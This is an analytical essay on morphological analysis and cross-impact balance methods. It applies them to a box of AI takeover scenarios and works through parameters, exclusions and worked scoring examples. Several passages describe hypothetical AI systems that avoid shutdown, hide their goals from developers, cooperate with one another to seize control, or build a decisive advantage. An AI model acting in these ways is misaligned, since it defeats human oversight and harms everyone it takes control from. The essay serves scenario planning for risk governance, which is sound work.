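|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box, outer | Jump | One | Outer | Unimportant | Intelligence explosion |
| Brain in a box, inner | Jump | One | Inner | Unimportant | Intelligence explosion |
| Flash Economy | Jump | Many | Outer | Not rated | Unclear: dependence by the second year |
| What Failure Looks Like, part 1 | Incremental | Many | Outer | Needed | Gradual |
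| Another Alignment Failure Story | Incremental | Many | Outer | Disputed | Not in the list |
| Production Web | Incremental | Many | Outer | Very high | Not in the list |
| What Failure Looks Like, part 2 | Incremental | Many | Inner | Not rated | Crisis |
| Kokotajlo's slow takeover | Incremental | One | Either | Not rated | Not in the list |

Only three of the eight rows have a settled value in every column. Some gaps are harmless. For example, Kokotajlo's winner could be outer or inner misaligned without changing the plot. The other gaps come from faults in the lists.

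### Faults in the lists

The three values should cover the possibilities, but none of them describes Kokotajlo's story. His system wins by building up a decisive advantage, without an intelligence explosion or a crisis, and there is a definite point at which nobody can stop it. "Another Alignment Failure Story" and "Production Web" don't fit any of the values either, since in both the takeover becomes irreversible once the systems together are strong enough to resist any attempt to stop them.

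The repair is to add a fourth value, "decisive advantage built up without an explosion", which brings the box to 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 96 configurations. The value excludes explosions because an intelligence explosion also produces a decisive advantage, and the two would otherwise overlap. The addition is useful to the ministry because officials can watch a gradual build-up, such as a steady rise in one developer's share of the world's computing hardware, and may still have time to act.

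It is hard to say how large a share would be dangerous. If AI research accelerates while the rest of society does not, a one-year lead could be as much of an advantage as a century's lead today. If everything accelerates together, a one-year lead would be as hard to win as a century's lead is now. The outcome will probably fall between these extremes, so the ministry should keep the combination of incremental progress and a single winner in the box.

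Competitive pressure has a different fault. "Needed" describes the role that pressure plays in a story, while "very high" describes its strength, so a story could have both values. This caused the researchers trouble with "Another Alignment Failure Story". In their comparison, they judged the pressure somewhat higher than in part 1 of "What Failure Looks Like", unless AI progress is faster, because firms must keep deploying systems after visible accidents. In a follow-up, they judged it lower, because society works harder to correct the systems' mistakes. Both judgements are reasonable, since one concerns the pressure to deploy and the other the effort to correct mistakes.

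The pressure to deploy and the effort spent on repairs should be separate parameters. The pressure can be rated by what it overcomes: nothing, experts' warnings, or visible disasters. The repair effort can be negligible, moderate or strong. The researchers considered their original three variables sufficient to distinguish the stories, but part 1 of "What Failure Looks Like", "Another Alignment Failure Story" and "Production Web" all combine incremental progress, many systems and outer misalignment. The new parameters distinguish them. In part 1 of "What Failure Looks Like", firms ignore warnings and make some repairs. In the other two stories, firms keep deploying despite disasters, but they repair a great deal in "Another Alignment Failure Story" and almost nothing in "Production Web".

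The researchers separated these three stories by how bad the training target is. In part 1, the developers' measures are rich enough that the world keeps looking fairly good, and the researchers think the systems are about as likely as not to leave some people alone. In "Another Alignment Failure Story" the measures are easier to fool, so people lose control earlier and are more likely to die. "Production Web" has the crudest target, and human extinction is its only likely outcome. An analyst could therefore split "outer" into three values. Whether the split is worth making depends on the decision being analyzed. A ministry choosing how to pay for repairs needs the repair parameter, while a developer choosing what to train its systems on needs the finer scale of misalignment.

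### The combination nobody had written

The three original variables give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and the stories cover seven of them. The definitions allow the eighth, which combines a sudden jump, many systems and inner misalignment.

It is easy to write a story for it. A breakthrough training method leaks, and a dozen developers use it within weeks. Their systems all pass the same tests, but as a side effect of the method, they have all learned to avoid being shut down. Because their goals are alike, they have good reason to cooperate, and together they can take control even when each is weaker than a lone system would need to be. In "Flash Economy" a regulator could at least read the companies' training targets and object to them. Here the targets might be excellent, so a regulator who read them might find nothing to object to.

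This is Zwicky's "Why not?" applied to AI, and it's the best evidence that the exercise was worth doing. None of the seven stories describes the empty combination, though anyone might have thought of it, since it differs from "Flash Economy" in one value and from part 2 of "What Failure Looks Like" in another.

### Does a box only rearrange what its authors already thought?

The University of Udine handbook warns that a box built without insightful thinking will give weak results. In *The Power of Morphological Thinking*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (2020) makes the criticism more sharply by repeating a joke that the method is an infallible way to make correct decisions, but only if your name is Zwicky.

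Dyson's account of the war suggests that morphological analysis did not always work even for Zwicky. In 1940 Zwicky went to Britain to promote long aerial mines, wires several miles long that hung from parachutes or balloons with explosives at the bottom. Patrick Blackett, a physicist and former naval officer, pointed out that German aircraft could cross the coast in far less time than it would take to put up a barrier of them. Zwicky never imagined microwave radar or computer-aided code-breaking, which gave the Allies an advantage. A complete list of ways to destroy aircraft in the air would not have included these inventions, because they were ways of finding out where the enemy was and what he planned.

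Dyson names a second person who succeeded with the method, Theodore Taylor, who used it at Los Alamos to design small nuclear weapons. But Taylor learned it from Zwicky in person, so his success is little evidence of how well it works for a committee. Zwicky thought that prejudice and narrow ideology made the method harder to apply in sociology and statecraft, but that it could do the most good there.

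Ritchey replies that the method has built-in "garbage detection". When people have to judge whether one value is compatible with another, they soon find that they can't if a parameter is badly defined or a value is missing. The confusion over competitive pressure supports him, because it is easy to agree that such pressure matters, and the researchers became confused only when they had to say which of two stories had more of it.

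His reply covers missing combinations and missing values, but not missing parameters. In all seven stories, the AI systems are highly agentic (they pursue large goals and carry out long plans on their own) and capable across a wide range of tasks. An analyst who took parameters only from the differences between the stories would leave out agency and generality, but every story would still fit, so the box would look complete. The two researchers noticed the gap because they had listed both features separately and then saw that neither varied.

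The box should include generality as a parameter. A system might be mediocre at most things but so good at hacking or persuasion that it could take control anyway, and in 2021 the researchers found very little discussion of such cases. They rejected takeovers by non-agentic systems as implausible, since a system that plans worse than people do is unlikely to take control of the future from them. An analyst who agrees should treat agency as a fixed assumption, because adding it as a parameter would double the size of the box and fill half of it with futures already ruled out.

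Limiting the box to AI takeover leaves out more than any of its lists does. Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked AI safety and governance researchers what form an existential catastrophe caused by AI would have taken if one had occurred. On average, the respondents gave about half of the probability to the brain in a box and the two parts of "What Failure Looks Like" together. They gave another 26 percent to war and misuse by people, which a box about AI takeover excludes by definition, and 25 percent to other causes, some of which were variations on the first three scenarios.

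### Takahashi's branch points

Another way to find missing parameters is to look at a set chosen for a related question. Takahashi's *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023, translated from a 2018 Japanese paper) starts from limits on what machines can do and identifies six constraints.

| Constraint | Question |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Can an engineered system cope with unfamiliar situations as people do, at a realistic cost? |
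| Self-improvement | Can a system design a better version of itself without extra computing power? |
| Thermodynamic efficiency | How much computation can it get from a given amount of energy? |
| Physical infrastructure | How quickly can it improve its own hardware, when experiments take time? |
| Relative advantage | Can it predict its rivals well enough to dominate them? |
| Locality | How far can it spread out before communication delays slow its decisions? |

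The answers lead to four outcomes. In the *upper-bound* scenario, machines never learn to operate without human instructions. In the *ecosystem* scenario, many autonomous systems depend on one another and on people, and nobody can switch the network off, just as nobody could switch off the power grid today. In the *multipolar* scenario, one system could in principle dominate, but treaties or other political factors prevent it. In the *singleton* scenario, one system dominates.

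Takahashi thinks a singleton could form only under demanding conditions. Many prediction problems become exponentially harder as the number of variables grows, so a system with twice the computing power of its rivals can look only slightly further ahead. It would need orders of magnitude more computing power to be sure of staying in front. He makes an exception for a system that gains a temporary lead by luck and makes it permanent before the others catch up. Kokotajlo's slow takeover could happen that way.

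He draws this as a graph that branches from the present, not as a box. A box with six yes-or-no constraints would have 2⁶ = 64 configurations, many of them pointless. If machines never become autonomous, for example, there is no reason to ask how well one of them predicts its rivals. A graph skips such questions, but whoever draws it has to decide in advance which questions come first and which combinations to ignore, and those decisions are harder for a reader to check than a full table.

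The 64 configurations would also not be enough to tell his four outcomes apart. Takahashi suggests that the split between the singleton and multipolar scenarios may depend on whether designers can limit the systems' tendency to acquire resources. This is not one of the six constraints, so an analyst would have to add it. The six constraints also leave out the systems' goals. A singleton that serves people well and one that exterminates them would occupy the same place in his graph, so the graph alone is a poor guide to takeover.

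Takahashi's ecosystem can consist of systems below, at or above human level. People could therefore lose control to machines less capable than themselves, simply because they could no longer manage without them. The seven stories lack this possibility. Part 1 of "What Failure Looks Like" describes a similar loss of control, but its systems end up much more sophisticated than people.

A ministry could add capability level to its box as a parameter with Takahashi's three values. The three levels of repair effort raise the number of configurations from 96 to 288, and including generality raises it to 576. Adding capability level brings the total to 1,728. Many of these, such as an intelligence explosion among systems that never reach human level, can be struck out because two of their values contradict each other.

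## Removing combinations that cannot hold together

In cross-consistency assessment, analysts judge every pair of values from different parameters and delete each configuration that contains an impossible pair. For example, an intelligence explosion is incompatible with AI systems that never reach human level. Marking that pair as impossible deletes the 144 configurations that contain both values, so analysts don't have to read all 1,728 to find them.

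Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, explains the procedure with a study of how well Swedish rescue services had prepared for accidents with hazardous materials. The group takes two parameters at a time and asks whether they are directly connected, meaning that some value of one rules out some value of the other. If they are not, it leaves that part of the table blank. If they are, it checks whether each pair of values can exist together. The group decided that a rescue service could not have a full preparedness plan but staff with only basic training, so it marked that pair with an X. Ritchey tells groups to write down their reasons on the spot, because clients will later ask why a pair is impossible and whether the group really believes the pairs it left open are possible.

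### Why judging pairs stays feasible

If the parameters have *n*₁, *n*₂, …, *n*ₖ values, the number of pairs to judge is

*D* = Σ *n*ᵢ*n*ⱼ, summed over every pair of parameters.

A quicker way to get the same number is to square the total number of values, subtract the square of each parameter's number of values, and halve the result. The takeover box has five parameters, with 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3 values. These add up to 12 and their squares add up to 30, so there are (144 − 30)/2 = 57 pairs.

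Ritchey tabulates how the two counts grow when every parameter has four values:

| Parameters | Pairs to judge | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 96 | 256 |
| 6 | 240 | 4,096 |
| 8 | 448 | 65,536 |

Adding a parameter with *n* values multiplies the number of configurations by *n*, but adds only *n* pairs for each value already in the box. Expanding the takeover box from 72 to 1,728 configurations raises the number of pairs only from 57 to 191. At a minute per judgement, a group with eight four-value parameters could judge every pair in a working day, but would need about 27 working weeks to judge every configuration.

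A few exclusions can also remove a large share of the box. A configuration with *k* parameters contains *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs of values and remains only if none of them is excluded. If analysts rule out each pair with an independent probability of 5 percent, the expected share of configurations remaining is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, with five parameters and 0.95⁴⁵, or about 10 percent, with ten.

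Real exclusions overlap, so they remove fewer configurations than this formula predicts. In *Visualizing General Morphological Analysis via Multidimensional Scaling*, Kempf (2015) built a morphological box for four friends planning a holiday, with six parameters and 16,200 configurations. Ruling out 43 of its 397 pairs of values left 4,641 configurations, or 29 percent of the total, compared with the 18 percent the formula predicts. Ritchey's work suggests this is because the impossible pairs cluster where one parameter's highest values meet the other's lowest when values run from low to high, so many of them rule out the same configurations.

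### Three grounds for excluding a pair

Ritchey's three grounds are logical contradiction, empirical implausibility and normative unacceptability.

A *logical* exclusion follows from what the words mean. In the Swedish bomb-shelter study, one parameter covered where to build and included "only largest cities", while another covered policy and included giving everybody the same quality of shelter. No government could do both. Some modellers think such a contradiction shows that the two parameters overlap and should have been fixed earlier. Ritchey replies that one parameter came from a feasibility study and the other from a government programme, so the planners needed to see the clash. That is a good defence when the parameters record the positions of different parties, but not when an analyst lists a single unknown twice, as with the speed of AI progress and the time regulators have to respond.

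An *empirical* exclusion rests on what people know about the world. Analysts in a Kobe disaster study ruled out preventing earthquakes, although good building methods can limit the damage. Ritchey adds that this holds only for now. With AI, such knowledge can go out of date quickly. In spring 2025, planners could reasonably have ruled out a near future in which bots forecast as well as professionals, but a year later they would have had to reconsider those pairs. An empirical exclusion about AI should therefore be dated.

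*Normative* exclusions rest on what people think ought to happen. Some are practical, as when the fire chiefs in the hazardous-materials study said that Sweden could give specialised equipment to nearly every rescue service, but that doing so without training would be bad policy. Others are ethical, as when participants in workshops for an Asian education ministry had to decide which purposes, if any, could justify assessing pupils' moral values. In his later overview, Ritchey says that analysts should use normative exclusions with care and label them clearly.

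Normative exclusions suit a box of options, because a ministry can decline an option, but they do not belong in a box of futures. Every configuration in the takeover box is unacceptable, so a normative test would empty it. A group is more likely to err by calling a future implausible because it is embarrassing. Officials might, for example, dismiss a future in which their own laboratory approves the system that later takes over.

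Zwicky, who worked by hand, sorted pairs only into possible and impossible. With software, Ritchey could add a third mark, K, for pairs that are possible but far-fetched, and analysts can include or exclude the configurations that contain such pairs. Ritchey warns against adding many more grades because the scale can easily become more detailed than the group's knowledge supports.

### From 72 configurations to 44

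Three exclusions are enough to show how this works in the takeover box.

The first pair is a sudden jump in capability with gradual loss of control. The value "gradual" comes from a story in which people lose control little by little because the systems improve little by little. A sudden jump contradicts this by definition, so the exclusion is logical. It removes 12 configurations and leaves 60.

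The next excluded combination is a single system with gradual loss of control. A lone system has to become able to defeat everybody else, and that usually happens at a definite point. This exclusion is a judgement, because one developer's system might run in most ministries, banks and power companies, and people might hand it more decisions each year without ever noticing a turning point. It covers 12 configurations, but earlier exclusions had already removed six of them, so 54 remain.

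The last excluded pair is incremental progress with unimportant competitive pressure. The two researchers who compared the takeover stories reasoned that a slow takeover gives people years of warning, so something has to explain why firms keep deploying the systems. This exclusion is also a judgement, because if the systems hide their goals from the start, there may be no accidents, and firms need no special pressure to keep selling a product that seems to work. Excluding the pair removes ten more configurations and leaves 44.

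Since two of the exclusions are judgements, the analysts should mark them K and report what happens if they are wrong:

| Change to the exclusions | Configurations left |
|---|---|
| None | 44 |
| Allow one system with gradual loss | 48 |
| Allow incremental progress with unimportant pressure | 54 |
| Allow both | 60 |

Excluding the combination of one system with gradual loss removed six configurations, but allowing it again restores only four. The other two remain excluded because they also combine incremental progress with unimportant pressure.

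Even the logical exclusion depends on a definition. If "gradual" described only how slowly people hand over decisions, a sudden jump inside a laboratory could precede a gradual loss of control in the wider economy. That pair would then be possible, and the two judgements alone would leave 50 configurations. In "Flash Economy", a sudden jump leads to full dependence only in the second year. An analyst who classed that as "gradual" would exclude a story that Critch had already written. After the assessment, analysts should therefore check that each known story still matches a remaining configuration. If one does not, a definition or an exclusion needs review.

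Analysts can also use the surviving configurations to see what one value implies for the others. If they select "gradual", only four configurations remain, all with incremental progress, many systems, and competitive pressure that is either needed or very high. The pair "gradual" and "unimportant pressure" disappeared without anyone judging it, because gradual loss requires incremental progress, which requires pressure.

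Ritchey warns against adding a direct exclusion where the connection is only indirect. In this box, marking "gradual" and "unimportant pressure" as incompatible would be such a mistake, but it would go unnoticed because 44 configurations would remain either way. If the analysts later redefined "gradual" and allowed it with a sudden jump, the redundant mark would exclude two configurations, leaving 48 instead of 50.

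Excluding combinations also can't make up for a value missing from the box. Adding the fourth point of no return, which is required for Kokotajlo's story, gives the box 66 pairs of values and 96 configurations, and the same three exclusions leave 64 of those configurations.

### Combinations that pass every pairwise check

Three values can be compatible in pairs and still be impossible together. Suppose the ministry wants to test every AI system before release, keep its laboratory small, and let developers release new systems every week. It can have any two of these, but not all three. A small laboratory can test every system if releases are rare, or keep up with weekly releases if it tests only a sample. A large laboratory could test every system even with weekly releases.

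Kempf's holiday box has the same problem. A stay of one to two weeks can cost 250 to 500 euros, a weekend in an all-inclusive hotel can cost that much, and people do spend a week or two in all-inclusive hotels. One to two weeks in an all-inclusive hotel for 250 to 500 euros therefore passes every pairwise check, though Kempf judged it unrealistic.

Kempf advises against checking all the triples as well, because a box can contain more triples than configurations. The takeover box has 134 triples and 72 configurations. Reading the 44 remaining configurations one by one is quicker, and it also catches contradictions among any number of values. Russell Rhyne, who developed the method further after Zwicky, recommended this final reading. According to Kempf, pairwise checks had cut one of Rhyne's boxes from 189,000 configurations to fewer than 100.

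For larger boxes, Kempf suggests picking out the groups of three parameters that are likely to interact. In the holiday example, these all included cost, which depends on several other choices. Kempf judged 678 triples and rejected 144, which cut the box from 4,641 configurations to 1,786. The reduction is large here, where the parameters share a budget, but Kempf expects the extra step to achieve little when parameters are nearly independent. For AI, the groups worth checking are those that involve money, computing hardware or skilled staff, since several plans may draw on the same supply.

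### Values that conflict now and fit later

Ritchey notes that the assessment does not cover direction or cause. A pair is compatible if both values can hold together, whichever came first, so analysts need to fill in only half of the table. The table therefore does not show the order of events.

Incremental progress and an intelligence explosion conflict only if they describe the same period. AI could improve incrementally for ten years until systems can do AI research themselves, and an intelligence explosion could follow. Kokotajlo's story likewise changes over time, starting with many systems and ending with one. An analyst who excluded the pair because an explosion is a sudden jump would reduce the box from 44 combinations to 36.

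The simplest remedy is to give each parameter a date, for example by defining speed as the rate of progress in the year before the takeover. Analysts who care about both periods can split speed into an early and a late parameter. This doubles the original box to 144 configurations but raises the number of pairs only from 57 to 81.

Putting a date on a configuration does not show whether the world could reach it from the previous one in the time available. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, model these changes directly for Germany's energy transition. They follow 15 factors in five-year steps from 2025 to 2050, so each run produces a chain of configurations. They use cross-impact balance, which scores how strongly one development promotes or hinders another, and they consider each pair of factors twice, once in each direction.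 They also warn that a configuration can be consistent by these scores without making a coherent story.

### The technosphere study

Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, used a language model to help assess which combinations could hold together. They were building scenarios of the technology on and around Earth in 1,000 years, to guide the search for signs of technology on other planets. Their table for economy, politics and society had 16 configurations, and their table for technology had 360.

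The researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to argue for and against the consistency of each pair. They then reviewed the arguments and made the final decision on every pair, scoring it from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency). For example, they excluded the pairing of rule by one person with a society without hierarchy. They say that Claude saved significant time but made some errors, which they corrected. Reading a fluent argument first may have swayed their scores, and scoring a sample of pairs before seeing the arguments would have shown by how much.

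| Table | Pairs | Score needed | Pairs excluded | Configurations before | Configurations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy, politics, society | 20 | 2 or 3 | 8 | 16 | 3 |
| Technology | 113 | 3 | 50 | 360 | 11 |

The two tables used different cut-offs, so a pair of moderate consistency counted as possible in one and impossible in the other. The figure of eleven therefore depends partly on the stricter cut-off. The study also removed unlikely futures along with impossible ones, whereas Ritchey would have marked many of the unlikely pairs K.

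The two tables together allow 16 × 360 = 5,760 configurations, of which 3 × 11 = 33 survived. The researchers judged each of the 33 as a whole by whether its underlying cultural stories fitted together, rather than making another 136 decisions to judge every pair across the tables. They kept 16, then merged similar ones into ten.

Only 0.6 percent of configurations survived the pairwise checks, which is a severe cut for such a distant horizon. The checks removed every future without organised world politics. Ritchey observes that models of the long-term future often keep many configurations, because people can't confidently rule out much that far ahead. The ten scenarios are useful as examples, which is how the researchers present them, but a future may be missing only because of a score of 2 in the pairwise checks.

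### How far judges agree

In *Cross-Impact Analysis with Crowdsourcing for Constructing Consistent Scenarios*, Thompson, Olugbara and Singh (2026) list inconsistent judgement and reliance on a few experts among the usual criticisms of methods that score pairs. They respond by recruiting more experts through a post on the social network X. Whether this helps depends on how much experts disagree and why.

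Recent tests on other rating tasks suggest that the disagreement can be large. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 human experts scored the same material from 1 to 5. The average correlation between two experts' rankings was only 0.158. Averaging over more judges helps. If *r* is the typical correlation between two judges, the average of *m* judges should correlate with the average of another *m* by about

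*mr* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0.158, this gives about 0.36 for panels of three and 0.75 for panels of sixteen. If experts disagreed this much about pairs of values, two three-person panels could easily produce quite different sets of futures. A larger panel would reduce these random differences but not the effect of an assumption that all its members share.

In the same study, a language model matched the experts' average better than the experts matched one another. That comparison favors the model, because an average is less noisy than any one person's judgments. A fairer benchmark is the correlation between a typical expert and the average of the other fifteen, which should be about 0.34.

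Models can also rank items well but score them too high or too low, which matters when a cut-off decides which combinations to keep. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025), a panel of models and a group of crop scientists rated farming advice on a 7-point scale. Their rankings agreed substantially, but the models scored every criterion between 1.42 and 2.27 points higher. In the management study, the model scored one criterion lower than the experts did, averaging 3.50 against their 4.59. A planner therefore can't apply one standard correction, and should set the model's cut-off by comparing its scores with people's on a sample of pairs.

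Realism is the rating most relevant to a consistency assessment. *PHMForge* (2026) compared a model's ratings with a human consensus on 30 industrial maintenance scenarios, using a 4-point scale. Agreement on realism was 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and the model rated the scenarios as more realistic than people did. A model with the same tendency would leave too many implausible pairs in the morphological box.

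Agreement among models is much higher, but it is weak evidence that they are right. *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models* (2026) had five models from different companies rate the complexity of decision scenarios, and their agreement was 0.997 out of 1. The study notes that this shows consistency, not correctness by a human standard. Ross and Ross use a single model to play five experts and instruct them to argue. They mention that different models could play the experts, but on this evidence that might add little diversity.

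None of these tests checked whether two values can coexist, so a ministry should run its own, with two panels filling in the 57 pairs separately. It should then count the configurations that each disagreement affects rather than rely on the share of matching answers. Two panels that each excluded three pairs, with none in common, would agree on 51 of the 57, or 89 percent, yet would keep different futures. Suppose instead that one panel made all three exclusions above and the other objected to two of them. Allowing one system with gradual loss would restore four configurations, while allowing incremental progress with unimportant competitive pressure would restore ten, so the panels should discuss competitive pressure first.

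## Scoring how developments push on one another

Two states can race to build advanced AI and still sign a binding safety agreement, so a panel that marks pairs only as possible or impossible has to keep that combination. The panel can't record that the race would strain the agreement from the day of signing. *Cross-impact balance analysis* scores such pressures numerically and keeps only the configurations in which the combined pressures don't push any value to change.

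Gordon and Hayward introduced the first cross-impact technique in 1968. Critics of later techniques objected that expert opinion was too weak a basis for elaborate calculation. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, developed cross-impact balance analysis in 2001 and described it in full in 2006. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) sets out a version in which the analyst only has to add scores and compare the totals.

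### The scores and the rule

For each value, experts judge how strongly it would directly promote or hinder each value of every other parameter. They usually score this from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes), with 0 for no direct effect. They score each pair of values in both directions, because rivalry may affect an agreement more than the agreement affects rivalry. The five-parameter takeover box has 57 pairs of values, so it would need 114 scores.

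To test a configuration, the analyst adds up the scores that each value receives from the chosen values of the other parameters. The configuration is consistent if, in every parameter, the chosen value scores at least as high as each alternative:

Σᵢ *C*ᵢⱼ(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ *C*ᵢⱼ(*z*ᵢ, *l*), for every parameter *j* and every value *l* of *j*

Here *z*ᵢ is the configuration's value for parameter *i*, *C*ᵢⱼ(*k*, *l*) is the effect of value *k* of parameter *i* on value *l* of parameter *j*, and the sum runs over all parameters except *j*. A tie counts as consistent.

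In the following invented example, rivalry between AI developers is high or low, a safety agreement between them is absent or binding, and their safety effort is low or high. Each row shows how one value affects the values in the columns.

| Effect of | High rivalry | Low rivalry | No agreement | Binding agreement | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High rivalry | | | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
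| Low rivalry | | | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| No agreement | +1 | −1 | | | +1 | −1 |
| Binding agreement | −2 | +2 | | | −2 | +2 |

Safety effort has no rows because in this example it affects neither of the other parameters.

The configuration of high rivalry, a binding agreement and high effort is inconsistent because two of its three values score lower than their alternatives. The agreement contributes −2 to high rivalry and +2 to low rivalry, so high rivalry trails by 4. High rivalry contributes −2 to the agreement and +2 to its absence, so the agreement also trails by 4. High effort gets −2 from rivalry and +2 from the agreement, and its total of 0 ties with low effort, which the rule allows.

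The next table does the same for all eight configurations. A positive number is how far the chosen value leads its alternative, and a negative number is how far it trails.

| Rivalry | Agreement | Effort | Rivalry's lead | Agreement's lead | Effort's lead | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | None | Low | +2 | +4 | +6 | Yes |
| High | None | High | +2 | +4 | −6 | No |
| High | Binding | Low | −4 | −4 | 0 | No |
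| High | Binding | High | −4 | −4 | 0 | No |
| Low | None | Low | −2 | −2 | 0 | No |
| Low | None | High | −2 | −2 | 0 | No |
| Low | Binding | Low | +4 | +2 | −6 | No |
| Low | Binding | High | +4 | +2 | +6 | Yes |

Only two of the eight combinations are consistent: an open race with little safety effort, and a calm world with a binding agreement and high safety effort. No pair of values in this box is contradictory, so a cross-consistency assessment would have kept all eight. In Weimer-Jehle's own example, five people influence one another's opinions on a public question, and only two of the 243 possible combinations of opinions are consistent.

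An analyst can also start from an inconsistent configuration and see where the pressures lead. In what Weimer-Jehle calls succession, the analyst replaces any value that doesn't have the highest score with the one that does, recalculates, and repeats. If the starting configuration combines high rivalry with a binding agreement, the procedure never settles. In one step, the agreement ends the rivalry and the rivalry destroys the agreement, and in the next step both return.

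If only one value can move at a time, the outcome depends on which moves first. The example ends in the open race if the agreement collapses first, and in the calm world if rivalry cools first. Every version of the procedure gives the same list of consistent configurations, but the same starting point can lead to different ones depending on the version. A ministry that has just brokered such an agreement would therefore want to know whether inspections can build trust faster than a developer can decide to cheat.

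### What adding up scores can and cannot capture

Because the method adds up scores, it is immune to one common bias. Weimer-Jehle proves that adding the same number to all of one value's effects on a given parameter leaves the consistent configurations unchanged, so a judge who scores everything one point too high doesn't affect the result. Language models rated farming advice much higher than crop scientists did, and an error of that kind would matter much less here than in an assessment with a fixed cut-off.

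Adding the scores also reveals some conflicts that pairwise exclusion misses. Suppose a law requiring tests of every AI system gives full testing +1, while a small laboratory and weekly releases each give it −1. Testing only a sample gets the opposite scores. Either the small laboratory or weekly releases alone would only cancel out the law, but together they outweigh it, so full testing fails with a total of −1 against +1 for sampling.

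Adding up scores doesn't work when the effect of one value depends on another. A serious AI accident might push friendly developers towards an agreement but make bitter rivals more secretive, so no single score for the accident fits both cases. Analysts can handle this by merging rivalry and accidents into one parameter with four values, but they then have more scores to fill in.

A single judgement can also decide the whole result. The example assumes that high rivalry hinders an agreement, but rivals sometimes sign treaties because they fear each other. Suppose the experts reverse those scores, so that high rivalry promotes an agreement and low rivalry makes one seem unnecessary. No configuration is then consistent, because fear leads to an agreement, the agreement reduces rivalry, and low rivalry lets the agreement lapse, after which rivalry returns. That cycle is easy to imagine, but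 the method finds no scenarios. *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (Ross, 2026) reports that Salo and colleagues had already criticised such methods because their consistency rules can admit few scenarios or none. If two panels disagree about the direction of an effect, they should run both versions of the table rather than average the scores to nearly zero.

### The test on the climate panel's scenarios

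In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published four storylines about the century's greenhouse gas emissions and many scenarios based on them. It presented the scenarios as equally plausible. In *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) tested these scenarios with cross-impact balances. They broke the storylines down into assumptions and scored how these affect one another, which let them compare the published scenarios with a very large number of combinations of assumptions that the IPCC had not written up.

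Schweizer's *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report* describes an earlier version of the test, from a doctoral thesis finished in 2010. The IPCC's published scenarios varied widely in consistency. Some captured trends that reinforce themselves, while others described unstable or transitional states. Futures with carbon-intensive energy were underrepresented. These futures, perhaps with higher emissions than any the IPCC had discussed, were perfectly consistent and stayed so when Schweizer varied the judgements. The scenarios with the lowest emissions became much more consistent when Schweizer strengthened the influence of global environmental policy.

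Schweizer adds that the result anticipated observations that emissions were tracking the IPCC's highest rates. But the cited studies date from 2006 to 2008, before the thesis was finished, so the match is weak evidence that the method can predict. The better evidence is that the carbon-intensive futures still appeared when the scores were changed, whereas the result in the rivalry example depends on one contestable number.

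Schweizer attributes the gap to people's visions of the future resembling present trends too closely. The remedy is to search all the combinations and make policy an explicit parameter. Kemp-Benedict (2012), in *Telling better stories*, agreed that the method should be useful for the next round of climate scenarios, but warned that the worldviews of the people who fill in the table shape the results and that the method's formality can hide this.

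The same test would suit published sets of AI scenarios, since small groups write most of them through discussion. But cross-impact balance studies of AI futures are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026. *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, a web page from ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart centre where Weimer-Jehle developed the method, lists energy, climate and sustainability as the method's typical fields. Ross and Ross had a language model supply the scores, but they studied the energy transition.

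*Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, a 2024 Stanford study, includes a runaway AI among five catastrophes that might strike before 2075. In its model, the world recovers from any single catastrophe within 25 years, but with a modest interaction effect, three to five catastrophes together put humanity on a path to extinction. The study assumes this interaction effect, so the extinction result is only as reliable as that assumption. Cross-impact scores would have required a judgement on each link, such as whether a world war makes a runaway AI more likely, and vice versa.

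### Futures that do not last

The consistency rule selects futures that would persist if nothing disturbed them. Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes the method as a way to identify "possible stable futures". Stability is a reasonable requirement for energy systems, which change over decades. The same requirement could exclude the most important AI takeover scenarios, because a takeover can happen during a brief unstable period and then be impossible to undo.

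Suppose an agreement is signed in the middle of a race, rivalry takes three years to cool, and each of those years carries a 10 percent chance of takeover. Fifty calm years follow, each with a 0.1 percent chance. The risk is then about 27 percent over the three unstable years and about 5 percent over the fifty stable ones. These numbers are also invented. In this example, an analyst who kept only consistent configurations would plan for the stable years and discard the period that carries most of the risk.

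Analysts could relax the rule to keep configurations that narrowly fail it. In the rivalry example, allowing a value to trail by 2 would bring back low rivalry without an agreement, but not the agreement signed during a race, where two values trail by 4. The configurations that break the rule by the widest margin return last, and they may be the most dangerous.

Ross offers a better remedy by following a path over time and measuring at each step how far the current configuration is from consistency. The measure is the smallest lead in the configuration, so a negative number is how far the worst-placed value trails. In the example, one path begins at −4, with an agreement signed during a race. If the agreement collapses first, the measure falls to −6, because developers are now in an open race but still putting high effort into safety. When they then cut that effort, the path settles at +2.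 The measure is lowest just before safety effort drops, which is when a ministry would most want to intervene.

Ross separates four reasons why paths differ, and runs a set of simulations for each:

- a single strong shock in one period
- a different set of influences for the whole path, with shocks to match
- scores drawn at random from a range that can widen over time
- ordinary random disturbances, for comparison

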